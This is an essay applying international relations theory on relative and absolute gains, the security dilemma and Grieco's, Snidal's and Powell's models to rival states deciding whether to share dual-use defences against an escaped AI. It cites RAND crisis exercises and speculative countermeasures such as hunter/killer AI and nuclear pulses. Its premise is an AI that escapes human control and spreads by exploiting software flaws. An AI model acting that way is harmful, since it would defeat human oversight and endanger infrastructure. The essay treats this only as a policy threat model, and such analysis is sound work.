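# Relative Gains and Dual-Use Defences Among Rivals Facing a Common AI Threat

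## Why a defence against AI can also threaten a rival

States that compete for power may still share an interest in defending themselves against artificial intelligence (AI) that has escaped human control. Suppose two rival states, A and B, both fear an AI that spreads from machine to machine by exploiting errors in software. State A has a model that finds and repairs such errors. If A lent the model to B, the AI would have fewer ways into B's power grid and hospitals. A would be safer too, since an AI running on B's machines could attack A from there. But the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and anyone who knows of a flaw can exploit it instead. A could use the same model to look for a way into B's networks, and B could do the same to A once it had a copy. Cyber defenders already use models that can both repair flaws and exploit them.

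A common AI threat is an AI system, or a class of systems, that endangers all the rivals at once. A's model is a dual-use defence because it protects against that threat and A can also use it against a human rival. Companies face a similar problem when a safety technique would also improve a competitor's product.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, run by the research organisation RAND from the spring of 2025, that simulated a crisis of roughly this kind. Fifty participants, seventeen of them current or former government officials, played the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI,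 they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could not easily do both. In the second half of the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame. Players in every run then called cooperation with China vital, but they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. This suggests that a common threat would not end the older rivalry, although the exercises cannot show how Beijing would respond, because all the participants played Americans.

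### Gains under anarchy

Scholars of international relations say that states exist in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them enforces their agreements or protects them. A state whose partner cheats has no court or police force to turn to.

An absolute gain is what a state gets from cooperation, regardless of what others get. If A's model fixes a thousand vulnerabilities in B's networks, those fixes are B's absolute gain, no matter how much A benefits.

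A relative gain is how much more or less a state gets than its partner. If a bargain closes a thousand security holes for state B and two hundred for state A, both are safer, but A has fallen behind B. Neorealists hold that anarchy forces states to worry about falling behind, while neoliberals think absolute gains are often enough for states to cooperate.

Part of the reason to worry is the security dilemma, which Herz (1950) named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side with no higher authority fear attack, so they gather power to protect themselves from the power of others. Their neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats even if nobody is greedy.

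Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states often have no such option. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy threatened other countries because it could raid their coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. Much like that navy, A's model can threaten a rival even if A intends it only for defence.

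Jervis uses Rousseau's Stag Hunt to show that a common goal is not enough to secure cooperation. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, which is the outcome each likes best. A hunter's second choice is to chase a rabbit while the others stay, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to be left waiting for the stag after someone else has gone. So he stays only if he expects the others to stay, and any doubt about them spreads. States have a further worry, because a government that means well today cannot bind its successors.

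Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see how its partner behaves, but one that a single betrayal might ruin cannot, even if it mostly trusts its partner. A common AI threat makes it worse for everyone if states fail to cooperate, which by Jervis's reasoning favours cooperation, but it does not by itself reduce the harm a betrayed state would suffer. If state A lent state B a model that B could use to cripple A's power grid, lending would look wise only if the danger from the AI were very large or very near.

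### Jervis's four situations

The dilemma is not equally severe everywhere, and Jervis traces the difference to two variables.

One factor is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis splits this into two tests. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether striking first is an advantage, given the forces both sides already have.

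The other variable is whether an observer can tell offence and defence apart. Forts can stop an invader but cannot occupy a capital, while tanks can do both. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction hopeless because whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that many weapons cannot be classified this way but argues that some can. He gives this variable more weight because an advantage for the defence only softens the security dilemma, whereas a clear difference between offensive and defensive arms nearly abolishes it.

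Together the two variables produce four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and may do best by striking first. | The dilemma remains, but a step that makes one side safer costs the other side less safety than it adds, so both can be fairly secure. |
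| **Observers can tell offence from defence** | No security dilemma, because peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone. Aggression can still succeed, but it gives warning. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because its leaders believed that attack would win quickly. Trench warfare proved them wrong, and Jervis argues that if they had understood their own technology better, they would have been in the doubly stable case. He thinks that for most of history, defence has been stronger than offence but hard to distinguish from it.

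A's flaw-finding model belongs in the top row, but it is harder to say which column it belongs in. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that a country's AI industry offers many points of attack, and that partial protection may help little because an adversary can pick whatever remains exposed. This favours offence, but a defender has the source code of its own systems and can search it first. The balance could also change from year to year as models improve.

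Jervis's scheme also needs adjusting, because he had in mind two states arming against each other, and here there is a third party, the AI. A tool may be purely defensive towards the AI but offensive towards the rival, so B needs to know whether A will use its model only on the AI.

A could try to prove it. In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control across 24 military technologies, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why such proofs are hard to give. Their version of Jervis's second variable is whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. They add integration, meaning how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. Nuclear technology is hard to classify from outside, but it occupies a niche, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about the rest of the country's forces. Warships are part of a large maritime industry, and inspectors in the shipyards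 could learn too much, but anyone can recognise a warship without going in. Technologies such as drones and cyber weapons are both hard to classify and widely integrated, so checking them takes intrusive inspections that reveal other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this region the "dead zone", and states have failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they put AI there too.

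Their subject is limits on weapons rather than sharing defences. The same difficulty applies to sharing defences, though, and may be worse, because B has to tell one use of a program from another when the same military unit may be responsible for both.

### Three defences and their other uses

An aligned system is an AI that reliably does what its developers or users intend. It can do work against a dangerous AI that people are too slow to do, such as searching code for flaws or tracking copies of the dangerous AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers two more aggressive tools, both speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would follow the rogue AI onto infected machines and remove it. To work worldwide, either tool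 would have to run on machines in both A and B, and a program that can enter B's computers and delete an AI can presumably delete other things. Vermeer's own concern is that such tools might slip out of control or fail against a sophisticated opponent.

Aligned systems also help against a human rival, because a commander can delegate more to a machine that does as instructed. An observer in B would struggle to tell what A had built its systems for. Vaynman and Volpe note that AI tools for defending networks share their underlying architecture with offensive ones. The two may differ only in their instructions, which A can rewrite at any time.

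How much of this work a state can do depends on its compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. With more compute, A can check more software and study captured copies of the hostile AI faster, but it can also train stronger models for planning operations or designing weapons. B can see a data centre from a satellite, and probably estimate its size from the electricity it draws. B could recognise a hull in a shipyard, but it cannot tell from outside what the chips are calculating. To find out, B would need access to the programs and data inside, and A's banks, laboratories and armed forces may all have work running in the same building.

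Threat intelligence covers weaknesses and past incidents, including which flaw the AI used, which machines it reached and how the victims noticed. The RAND players wanted much of this information, asking who was behind the attack, which vulnerability it had exploited and which infrastructure to disconnect first. Defenders can use a list of unrepaired flaws to decide what to fix, but attackers can use it to find where to break in. Sharing intelligence also exposes the sender, because B can learn what A's sensors can see from a report on how A detected an intrusion. B's response to the report reveals little about its intentions, since it can repair its own systems, as a good partner would, and quietly keep the flaw for use against anyone who has not.

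### Convertibility

The three defences differ in convertibility, which is how easily their holder can turn a gain in defence against AI into power over a human rival. A holder can use knowledge of an unrepaired flaw against a rival with hardly any conversion. Converting compute takes a new workload and someone with the expertise to use it. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to speed up such conversions generally, and suggest that a military could convert civilian systems in hours instead of the months it once took.

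Other measures are much harder to turn against a rival. Mueller observes that many ways of making a country's AI industry more resilient pose little or no threat to anyone else, and that the ability to trace an attack to its author seems entirely desirable. Backup systems for hospitals and water supplies, which the RAND players also wanted, look similarly harmless.

However, convertibility is rarely zero. Jervis notes that criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests, and that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without effective air defences over the battlefield. Similarly, a state that has repaired all its own networks can attack its rival's with less fear of retaliation in kind. Even a purely protective gain may worry B if only A has it.

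A defence that could also be used to attack can alarm rivals even when they can see it clearly. The most drastic option Vermeer examines is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out the electronics on which a rogue AI depends. Covering an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Other countries would easily see the detonations and, unless persuaded otherwise beforehand, would take them for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks they might well retaliate in kind.

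State A therefore has two unattractive choices. If it keeps its model to itself, B has reason to fear what A will do with it, and the AI can operate more easily on B's machines. If A shares the model, B may become less suspicious but more dangerous. Mueller sees the same tension in technology sharing generally, which can ease a rival's hostility but also tends to increase its ability to attack.

Jervis notes that fear holds coalitions together more readily than the prospect of gain does, which gives some grounds for hope. Yet three of the coalitions against Napoleon dissolved before his defeat, partly because their members wanted different things and partly because each was tempted to leave the fighting to the others. The question is therefore when a shared danger outweighs the fear that a partner will gain more.

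## The dispute over absolute and relative gains

Kenneth Waltz, who set out the neorealist position in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), thought that states would often fail to cooperate even when both stood to gain. An insecure state asks "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both sides will benefit. If the gains are divided two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Waltz needed to assume only that neither side could be sure what the other would want later, not that either was hostile.

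### Cooperation without an enforcer

In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane (1985) accepted that states exist in anarchy, but argued that self-interested states can often enforce agreements themselves. Their success depends on how far their interests overlap, how much they care about future dealings and how many states are involved.

Neoliberals usually worked with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose A and B decide every month whether to send each other an honest report on AI incidents. If both send one, each gets 3. If both withhold, each gets 1. If only one withholds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. (Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer tournaments.) If A and B made this choice only once, both would withhold.

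Now suppose A and B expect to keep meeting, and B will stop reporting for good the first time A withholds. A can have 3 every month, or 5 once and then 1 every month after that. A does better by reporting honestly if it values each month more than half as much as the one before.

B's threat works only if B finds out that A has withheld something. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international regimes help with this. A regime is a set of rules and organisations for an area such as trade or oil. It gives its members information about one another and makes agreements easier to reach. It also links a government's current conduct to its future deals, so a government caught cheating has more to lose. Having fewer states involved also helps, because one cheat is easier to spot and punish among three states than among a hundred.

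All this assumes, as Keohane does, that states are egoists who care only about their own payoffs. Another state's gain or loss does not in itself make them better or worse off. If V is a state's payoff from an agreement and U is how much it values the agreement, then U = V.

### Grieco's objection

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that neoliberals had dealt with cheating and overlooked a second obstacle. A could be certain that B would keep an agreement to the letter and still refuse it, because B would come out of it stronger. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". Some may want to get ahead of everyone else, but all of them fear falling behind. He therefore gave the state's utility a second term:

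U = V − k(W − V)

V is still the state's own gain, and W is its partner's gain, so W − V is the gap between them. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to that gap. If k is 0.5, each unit by which B's gain exceeds A's lowers A's utility by half a unit. If k is zero, the formula becomes the neoliberals' U = V. Grieco compares k to the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly a state believes it must match a rival's new weapons.

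Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, to vary. It should be higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards a long-standing ally, higher in matters of security than in matters of prosperity, and higher for a state whose relative power is declining than for one on the rise. It should also be higher if states can easily turn their gains into capabilities in the same field, or carry those capabilities over into other fields. It should be lowest in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of states, such as Norway and Sweden, that are confident they will not fight each other. Even there, Grieco thought k would stay above zero, because a friend may one day become an enemy.

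By these criteria, k should be high between A and B, because they are old adversaries and the matter is security. The flaw-finding model could be used as a weapon with almost no changes, against banks as well as armies. Only the condition about declining power is less clear, since A and B cannot both be losing ground to each other. But the rival losing ground may well be the leader, which also has the best defences to share.

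Sensitivity to gaps can also make cheating harder to prevent. In the monthly exchange of reports, if k is 1, withholding while B reports is worth 10 to A instead of 5, because A also values its lead. A then keeps reporting only if it values each coming month more than about 78 per cent as much as the one before. This result depends on the formula treating a lead as a benefit, which is slightly at odds with Grieco's claim that states mainly fear falling behind. If A did not value a lead, the threshold would stay at 50 per cent, but B's cheating would hurt A more than it would if A ignored gaps altogether.

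Grieco and Keohane also expect states to prefer different kinds of agreement. Neoliberals expect states to prefer lasting arrangements, because a long future discourages cheating. Grieco expected a state that was unsure who would gain more to prefer an arrangement it could leave. Neoliberals favour small groups and deals that link several issues. Grieco thought a state might want more partners, so that a better bargain with one could offset a poor bargain with another, and might fear that linking issues would let a partner's advantages accumulate. For A and B, the neoliberal design would be a permanent pact covering models, compute and incident reports together. If they behaved as Grieco expected, they would be more likely to begin with a one-year agreement covering one kind of report.

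### What a common danger does to the sum

The formula can help examine how much a shared threat would help. Suppose A accepts any agreement for which U is above zero, the value of having no agreement. A then refuses when k exceeds V divided by the gap, W − V. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Situation | A's gain | B's gain | A refuses once k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bargain | 10 | 16 | about 1.67 |
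| A common danger adds 30 to both gains | 40 | 46 | about 6.7 |
| B can also convert the defence into power | 40 | 70 | about 1.33 |

In the ordinary bargain, B gains 6 more than A, so A refuses if k is above 10/6. The danger raises both gains by the same amount, because cooperation also averts a disaster. The gap is still 6, but A has four times as much to lose by refusing, so it refuses only if k is above 40/6.

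In the last row, B can also use the defence against human rivals, which adds 24 to its gain. The gap grows to 30 and the limit falls to 40/30. A is harder to persuade than it was before the danger appeared, although its own gain is still 40. If convertibility adds more than 18 to B's gain, it cancels the whole effect of the danger.

The figure of 30 in this example depends on how likely A thinks the disaster is. If A thought it a tenth as likely, the danger would add 3 instead of 30, and if B took the same view, the limit without conversion would be only about 2.2. Two governments that disagree about the risk from AI will therefore disagree about the bargain, even if they are equally suspicious of each other. The example also assumes that the gain of 30 comes from cooperation. If A could protect itself just as well alone, the danger would give it no reason to share anything.

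The table counts convertibility in W, as extra gain for B, whereas Grieco treated it as one of the factors that raise k. An analyst who did both might count the same fear twice. The formula also represents the danger to A only through the gap between the two sides' gains. If A and B could convert the defence equally well, their gains would rise together and the formula would make A more willing to share. Yet each would then have a new weapon against the other, and if the weapon favoured whoever struck first, both might be less safe.

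The state that gains more can sometimes narrow the gap by compensating the other. If B gave A 2 units in the ordinary bargain, A would have 12 and B 14, and the limit would rise from 1.67 to 6, nearly as high as when the common danger adds 30 to each side. In Grieco's examples of such side-payments, Sweden offered to put up most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry, and Italy and Ireland received special subsidies for joining the European Monetary System. Compensation may be harder to arrange for a dual-use defence. B could pay A in money or chips, but B would still have the model, and A might not think any payment worth the risk.

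### Does the formula fit the theory?

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional Realism*, accepted the realist premises but argued that Grieco had drawn too gloomy a conclusion from them. Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its role if it expects its partners to gain more, even if its own gain is large. Lieshout pointed out that Grieco's utility formula does not imply this. If a state would gain 25 and its partner 60, with k at 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. Because this is positive, the state should accept, although Grieco's verbal rule implies that it should refuse.

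Lieshout saw this as a defect in the formula, since Grieco had introduced k to show why cooperation is hard. It seems at least as reasonable to keep the formula and drop the verbal rule, under which a state would turn down a bargain that saved it from ruin. Lieshout's other main objection also supports dropping the rule. He argued that Grieco had neglected the status quo, meaning what a state can expect if it does not cooperate. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance against a common enemy, but it will still join if the alternative is certain destruction.

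That is the best case for cooperation against an escaped AI. It requires no goodwill between the rivals, but the danger must be severe enough and A must believe that joining B would avert it. In Lieshout's case, the enemy brings certain destruction and the alliance prevents it. A government deciding whether to share a defence against AI would probably have to act on much weaker evidence, both that the danger is so severe and that sharing would avert it.

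Lieshout adds that states are less sensitive to gaps in gains when their capabilities differ. A very strong state can let a weak partner gain more without much worry. If the two leading AI powers are close in capability, they have more reason to worry, because a modest gain might change which of them is ahead.

### The Tokyo Round

Grieco wanted to test his theory where it was least likely to succeed. If relative gains mattered only between enemies, neoliberal theory could still explain most of world politics. He therefore studied economic relations among rich democracies, most of them military allies, which dealt with each other constantly and shared many institutions. He said that neoliberals wanting an equally hard test of their own theory should study military dealings between East and West.

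He already had some evidence in 1988 from countries that were not preparing for war. Plans for a European economic and monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976, and studies suggested that Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the gain. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation for years, then dropped its opposition in the late 1960s as it grew less worried about getting a satisfactory share alongside Sweden.

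The main test was Grieco's *Cooperation among Nations*, first published in 1990. The Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1979, had produced codes to limit non-tariff barriers, meaning obstacles to imports other than customs duties. For example, a government might buy only from domestic firms or write technical standards that foreign products could not easily meet. Grieco examined how well the parties followed the codes, and how they settled disputes and developed the rules further, between 1980 and 1987.

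Some codes worked better than others. Grieco traced much of the trouble to the European Community, which resisted stricter rules where it expected them to benefit the United States more. He concluded that realism explained the record better than neoliberalism, which focuses mainly on cheating and would have predicted that these partners would cooperate successfully.

This evidence is ambiguous because hard bargaining looks much like concern about relative gains. A state that cares only about its own payoff also has reason to reject an unequal offer if it thinks holding out will bring a better one. The European Community could have resisted an American proposal because it feared a stronger America, or because it wanted more for itself. To distinguish these motives, one would need a case in which a state gave up something it could not hope to recover, only to stop its partner gaining more.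 A government may also refuse to open its public contracts to foreign bidders because it wants to protect firms with influence at home.

The Tokyo Round therefore shows that close partners quarrel over shares, and it fits the view that they do so partly because they fear each other's gains. It cannot show how large k was. If allies did worry about relative gains in trade, rivals would presumably worry more about models that can break into power grids. But the trade negotiators faced no common danger, so their record cannot show how far such a danger would have outweighed the worry.

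### How far the two sides came together

In 1984 Keohane limited the problem of relative gains to goods such as status, which one state can have more of only if another has less. Charles Lipson, another neoliberal, expected it only in security relationships. Keohane and Martin later accepted in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that relative gains sometimes matter, and said that the useful question was when. The conditions they named were the number of major powers and whether offence or defence has the advantage. They also cited Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains have little effect if the absolute gains are substantial or more than two states are involved.

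Keohane and Martin were answering the realist John Mearsheimer, who had written that states considering cooperation must be concerned mainly with relative gains. They pointed out that he made an exception when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance because each side has nuclear forces that would survive a first strike. In their view, this was typical of realists, who stated a general law and added the conditions afterwards.

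They also argued that disputes over shares make institutions more useful. States often want to cooperate but disagree about which of several deals to adopt, and an institution can propose one for them to settle on. It can also tell them who is gaining what, for example by publishing alliance members' military spending, and reassure them that the gains will even out over time. In the case of A and B, an institution might record how many flaws each side had repaired with the shared model. It could not easily record how many flaws each had kept for later use, which is the gain A most needs to know about.

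In his 1988 article, Grieco had already answered the claim that relative gains matter only sometimes. He argued that conditions raise and lower k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, but never bring it to zero, because no government can know what its partner will want in future. Institutions that only catch cheats will therefore disappoint their members, who also want to see an acceptable balance of gains.

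*If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline*, an article on the debate, notes that both camps had by this stage accepted that concern for relative gains varies with circumstances, though neither thought this changed its conclusions. Both also thought that a shared danger can hold states together. Mearsheimer believed that the Soviet threat held NATO together, and in 1990 he predicted that the alliance would probably fall apart without it. Keohane and Martin, writing as NATO was preparing to take in new members, counted this prediction against him.

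Realists and neoliberals still disagreed about what to assume when the conditions are unclear. Realists assume k is high enough to matter unless evidence shows otherwise, while neoliberals want evidence that states are worried about relative gains before using that worry to explain anything. The formula could not settle the disagreement, because neither side had a good way to measure k independently of the decisions it was supposed to explain. For example, if A refuses an unequal bargain, one can always say that its k was high.

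An agreement between rivals to share defences against AI would come close to the hard test that Grieco set for neoliberals, but it would not necessarily settle the dispute, because both theories allow for cooperation if the danger is great enough. Stronger evidence would come from a state knowingly giving its rival the larger share of a convertible defence while the danger was still moderate, which Grieco would not expect, or from a state rejecting an agreement over a small, harmless inequality despite grave danger, which Keohane would find hard to explain.

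## Formal models of when relative gains prevent cooperation

In Grieco's formula, a gap in gains lowers the value of an agreement by an amount that depends on k. The formula doesn't show how much a given k would hinder cooperation between states that deal with each other repeatedly, or why a state would have a high k. Two game theorists took up these questions. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted the realist premise that states want to outdo one another, but found that it implied much less than realists supposed. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked what circumstances would make states behave as if they had that preference.

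### Two rivals

Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation when there are only two actors. The following example shows how, using illustrative numbers that are not Snidal's. Suppose state A values its own payoff minus r times B's payoff. If r is 0, A ignores what B gets, and if r is 1, A cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. This is Grieco's formula rescaled, with r = k/(1 + k), so k = 1 gives r = 0.5, and r reaches 1 only if k is infinite.

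A and B play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| What happens | A gets | B gets | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheats, B cooperates | 4 | 1 | 4 − r |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3r |
| Both cheat | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2r |
| A cooperates, B cheats | 1 | 4 | 1 − 4r |

They play over and over, and if A ever cheats, B will never cooperate again. Cheating gains A (4 − r) − (3 − 3r), or 1 + 2r, in the round when it happens. In every later round it costs A (3 − 3r) − (2 − 2r), or 1 − r. As r rises, the temptation grows and the punishment shrinks. If A values each round at a fraction d of the one before, it cooperates only when d is at least

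(1 + 2r) / (2 + r)

This threshold is 0.5 when r is 0, which is the neoliberal case, and 0.8 when r is 0.5. When r is 1, the threshold is 1, so no state that discounts the future at all will cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are then both worth zero to A, so B cannot deter A from cheating by threatening to cheat in return.

An r of exactly 1 is hard to believe, though, because a state with that r would be indifferent between both countries prospering equally and both being destroyed. Any government that prefers the first outcome has an r below 1, however suspicious it is of its rival.

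Snidal added that relative gains matter much less if the actors are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with. In a Stag Hunt, each hunter gets 4 if both stay and 2 if both leave. If only one leaves, he gets 3 and the hunter left waiting gets 1. When r is 0, a hunter who trusts his partner has no reason to leave. Leaving becomes tempting only when 3 − r exceeds 4 − 4r, which means r is above one third. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a mild one. At an r of 0.5, the hunters need a d of only 0.33 to keep cooperating, compared with 0.8 in the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

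A common danger can also have the opposite effect and turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Suppose the rivals can stop an escaped AI only if both cooperate, and stopping it adds D to each rival's payoff. Mutual cooperation is then worth (3 + D)(1 − r) to A. If D is greater than (1 + 2r)/(1 − r), this is more than A could get by cheating.

| r | Patience needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Patience needed in the Stag Hunt | Danger (D) that removes the temptation to cheat |
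|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | none | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no danger is large enough |

A sufficiently grave danger therefore overcomes any sensitivity to gaps short of total rivalry, though the danger required rises steeply as rivalry becomes nearly total. The danger removes only the temptation to cheat, so each side could still hold back for fear that the other will, as in Jervis's account of the stag hunt. The figures also assume that a side that cheats loses the whole of D. If A could keep B's model, withhold its own and still see the AI defeated, the temptation would return.

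### More than two

Snidal's best-known result is that relative gains matter less as the number of competitors grows. Suppose two of n states make a deal that gives each of them 1, while everyone else gets nothing. Each partner's gain over the average of the other states is

1 − 1/(n − 1)

With two states this is 0, because neither has moved ahead of the other. It is 0.5 with three states and 0.75 with five. So a state that cares only about its standing has a good reason to make the deal in a world of five states but none in a world of two. With three states, A can also lose standing by refusing, because B may make the deal with C instead, leaving A 1 behind the average of the other two.

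The effect of having more states can outweigh an unequal bargain. In the example from the dispute over Grieco's formula, A gained 10 and B gained 16. With only two states, A is 6 behind. If the other states gain nothing, A is 2 ahead of the average of the others with three states and 6 ahead with five.

An average can mislead, however, because A may not fear all other states equally. If only B could defeat A in a war, a large lead over weaker states does little to reassure A. Let w be the share of A's competitive worry directed at B, with the rest directed at states that gain nothing from the deal. A's score is then 10 − 16w, which is positive only if w is below 0.625. Adding more states raises A's score only to the extent that A shifts worry from B to them. Snidal himself allowed that relative gains could shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate, and there are few leading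 AI powers.

### The AI as a third actor

If the dangerous AI counts as a competitor, two rivals facing it are a three-actor case in Snidal's model. Snidal had states in mind and did not make this claim himself, but his arithmetic applies to any actor that the others want to stay ahead of.

On this reading, A and B each gain 1 from sharing a defence and the AI gains nothing, so both move 0.5 ahead of the average of their competitors. If sharing also sets the AI back by 1, for instance by shutting it out of machines it was using, each moves ahead by 1. In the common-danger example, which used larger numbers, A gained 40 and B gained 46, so A would accept if less than about 87 per cent of its worry was about B. When B could also convert the defence into power over A, B's gain rose to 70 and the limit fell to 57 per cent, so A would have to fear the AI nearly as much as it feared B.

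There are at least three reasons to be careful with this. One is that refusing to cooperate has different consequences when the third party is an AI rather than a state. Among three states, A hesitates to turn B down because B can deal with C instead. B can hardly go to the escaped AI for a better offer, so by refusing, A loses only the benefits of the joint defence.

The AI threat may also be temporary. If A expects to defeat the AI within a year and to live beside B for the rest of the century, its worry about B will soon return to its earlier level, and B will still have any power it gained in the meantime. A far-sighted government would therefore give B's gains more weight than the emergency alone suggests.

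The AI might also gain from the sharing. Suppose it captures a copy of the model that A sent to B, and that the copy is worth G to it. If A and B each gain 1, A's lead over the average gain of the other two falls from 0.5 to (1 − G)/2. The lead disappears when G is 1, and above that A would do better to share nothing. A might therefore hold back even if it trusted B's intentions completely, because it could still doubt B's ability to keep the model secure.

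### Where the concern comes from

Neoliberals and realists had explained their different conclusions by giving states different preferences. Powell looked instead at changes in the constraints states face. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller compares Powell's approach with how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a hundred competitors or none, and they explain differences in its behaviour by the market it is in.

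The cost of using force is the most important constraint here. A simplified example, loosely based on Powell's model, has three steps, and the numbers are again only illustrative.

1. A and B decide whether to make a bargain. If either refuses, neither gains anything.
2. Whoever gained more gets a military advantage. The odds in a war start even, and each unit of lead adds 1.5 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning.
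3. Each state decides whether to attack. Peace is worth 50 to each. In a war the winner takes 100 and the loser nothing, and both pay the cost of fighting.

Both states care only about their own totals, so k is zero throughout. The game can be solved by working backwards from the end. In the ordinary bargain, B gains 6 more than A, which raises B's chance of winning a war to 59 per cent. War is worth 59 to B minus the cost of fighting, and peace is worth 50, so B attacks if fighting costs less than 9.

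Whether A accepts the bargain depends on the cost of fighting, even though A's preferences stay the same. If fighting costs 20, B will not attack, and A can expect 10 from the bargain and 50 from the peace. That total of 60 is better than the 50 it would have without a bargain, so A accepts. If fighting costs 5, B will attack. A can then expect 10 from the bargain and 41 from the war, minus the 5 that fighting costs. That total of 46 is less than 50, so A refuses.

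The same calculation works for the bargains that involve a common danger, using the same gaps of 6 and 30.

| Bargain | B's chance of winning a war | B attacks if fighting costs less than | A's total if fighting costs 5 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | never attacks | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 59% | 9 | 46 | 60 | 60 |
| With a common danger | 59% | 9 | 76 | 90 | 90 |
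| With a common danger and a convertible defence | 95% | 45 | 40 | 25 | 90 |

When the danger is present and B cannot convert the defence, A shares at every cost of war shown. At a cost of 5, A shares even though it knows B will attack afterwards, because facing the AI alone would be worse. When B can convert the defence, A shares only if the cost of war is very high. A cost of 20 was enough to make the ordinary bargain safe, but here sharing would leave A with 25, so it refuses.

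B may lose from this as well. In the ordinary bargain with a war cost of 5, B would get 66 if A shared and both then kept the peace, compared with 50 with no bargain, so B would gladly promise not to attack. But once B had the gains, attacking would bring it 16 + 59 − 5, or 70. Since nobody can hold B to its promise under anarchy, the promise is not believable.

A's k is zero, and it refuses the ordinary bargain because it expects B to attack. An outsider using Grieco's formula might wrongly conclude from this refusal that A's k was above 1.67. Miller, drawing on a later article by Powell, says the whole debate mistook effects for causes. How much a state worries about gaps depends on its security, so theorists need to explain that worry rather than assume it. This is probably the most useful point from the 1991 models, because it means a government could reduce a rival's fear of unequal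 gains without changing anyone's character, for example by increasing an attacker's losses or by choosing defences that do little to change the odds of winning a war.

Miller goes further, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. He argues that states fight only over things they can divide, so a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other, and any benefits that follow are a dividend rather than an absolute gain. His example is the 1993 agreement between China and India to respect the existing line on their disputed border, which he counts as a relative loss for India whatever goodwill followed. The argument works for territory but fits a defence against AI less well, since a repaired hospital network in B takes nothing away from A. The two sides do, however, divide the power that comes with the tool that made the repair.

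### Replies and repairs

Grieco answered both models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), a three-way exchange. He thought Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons why states care about gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell discussed the advantages of placing the assumptions in states' preferences or in their constraints. Snidal and Powell both said they wanted a theory that drew on realism and neoliberalism together.

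Grieco's complaint about Powell is justified for at least one feature of the worked example, in which a lead matters only because it might win a war. Even without a war, a state that fell behind might have to give way in every later negotiation or lose allies to the stronger side. If so, states would still worry about relative gains even when war was expensive. One could reply that these are also constraints, which a fuller model could include.

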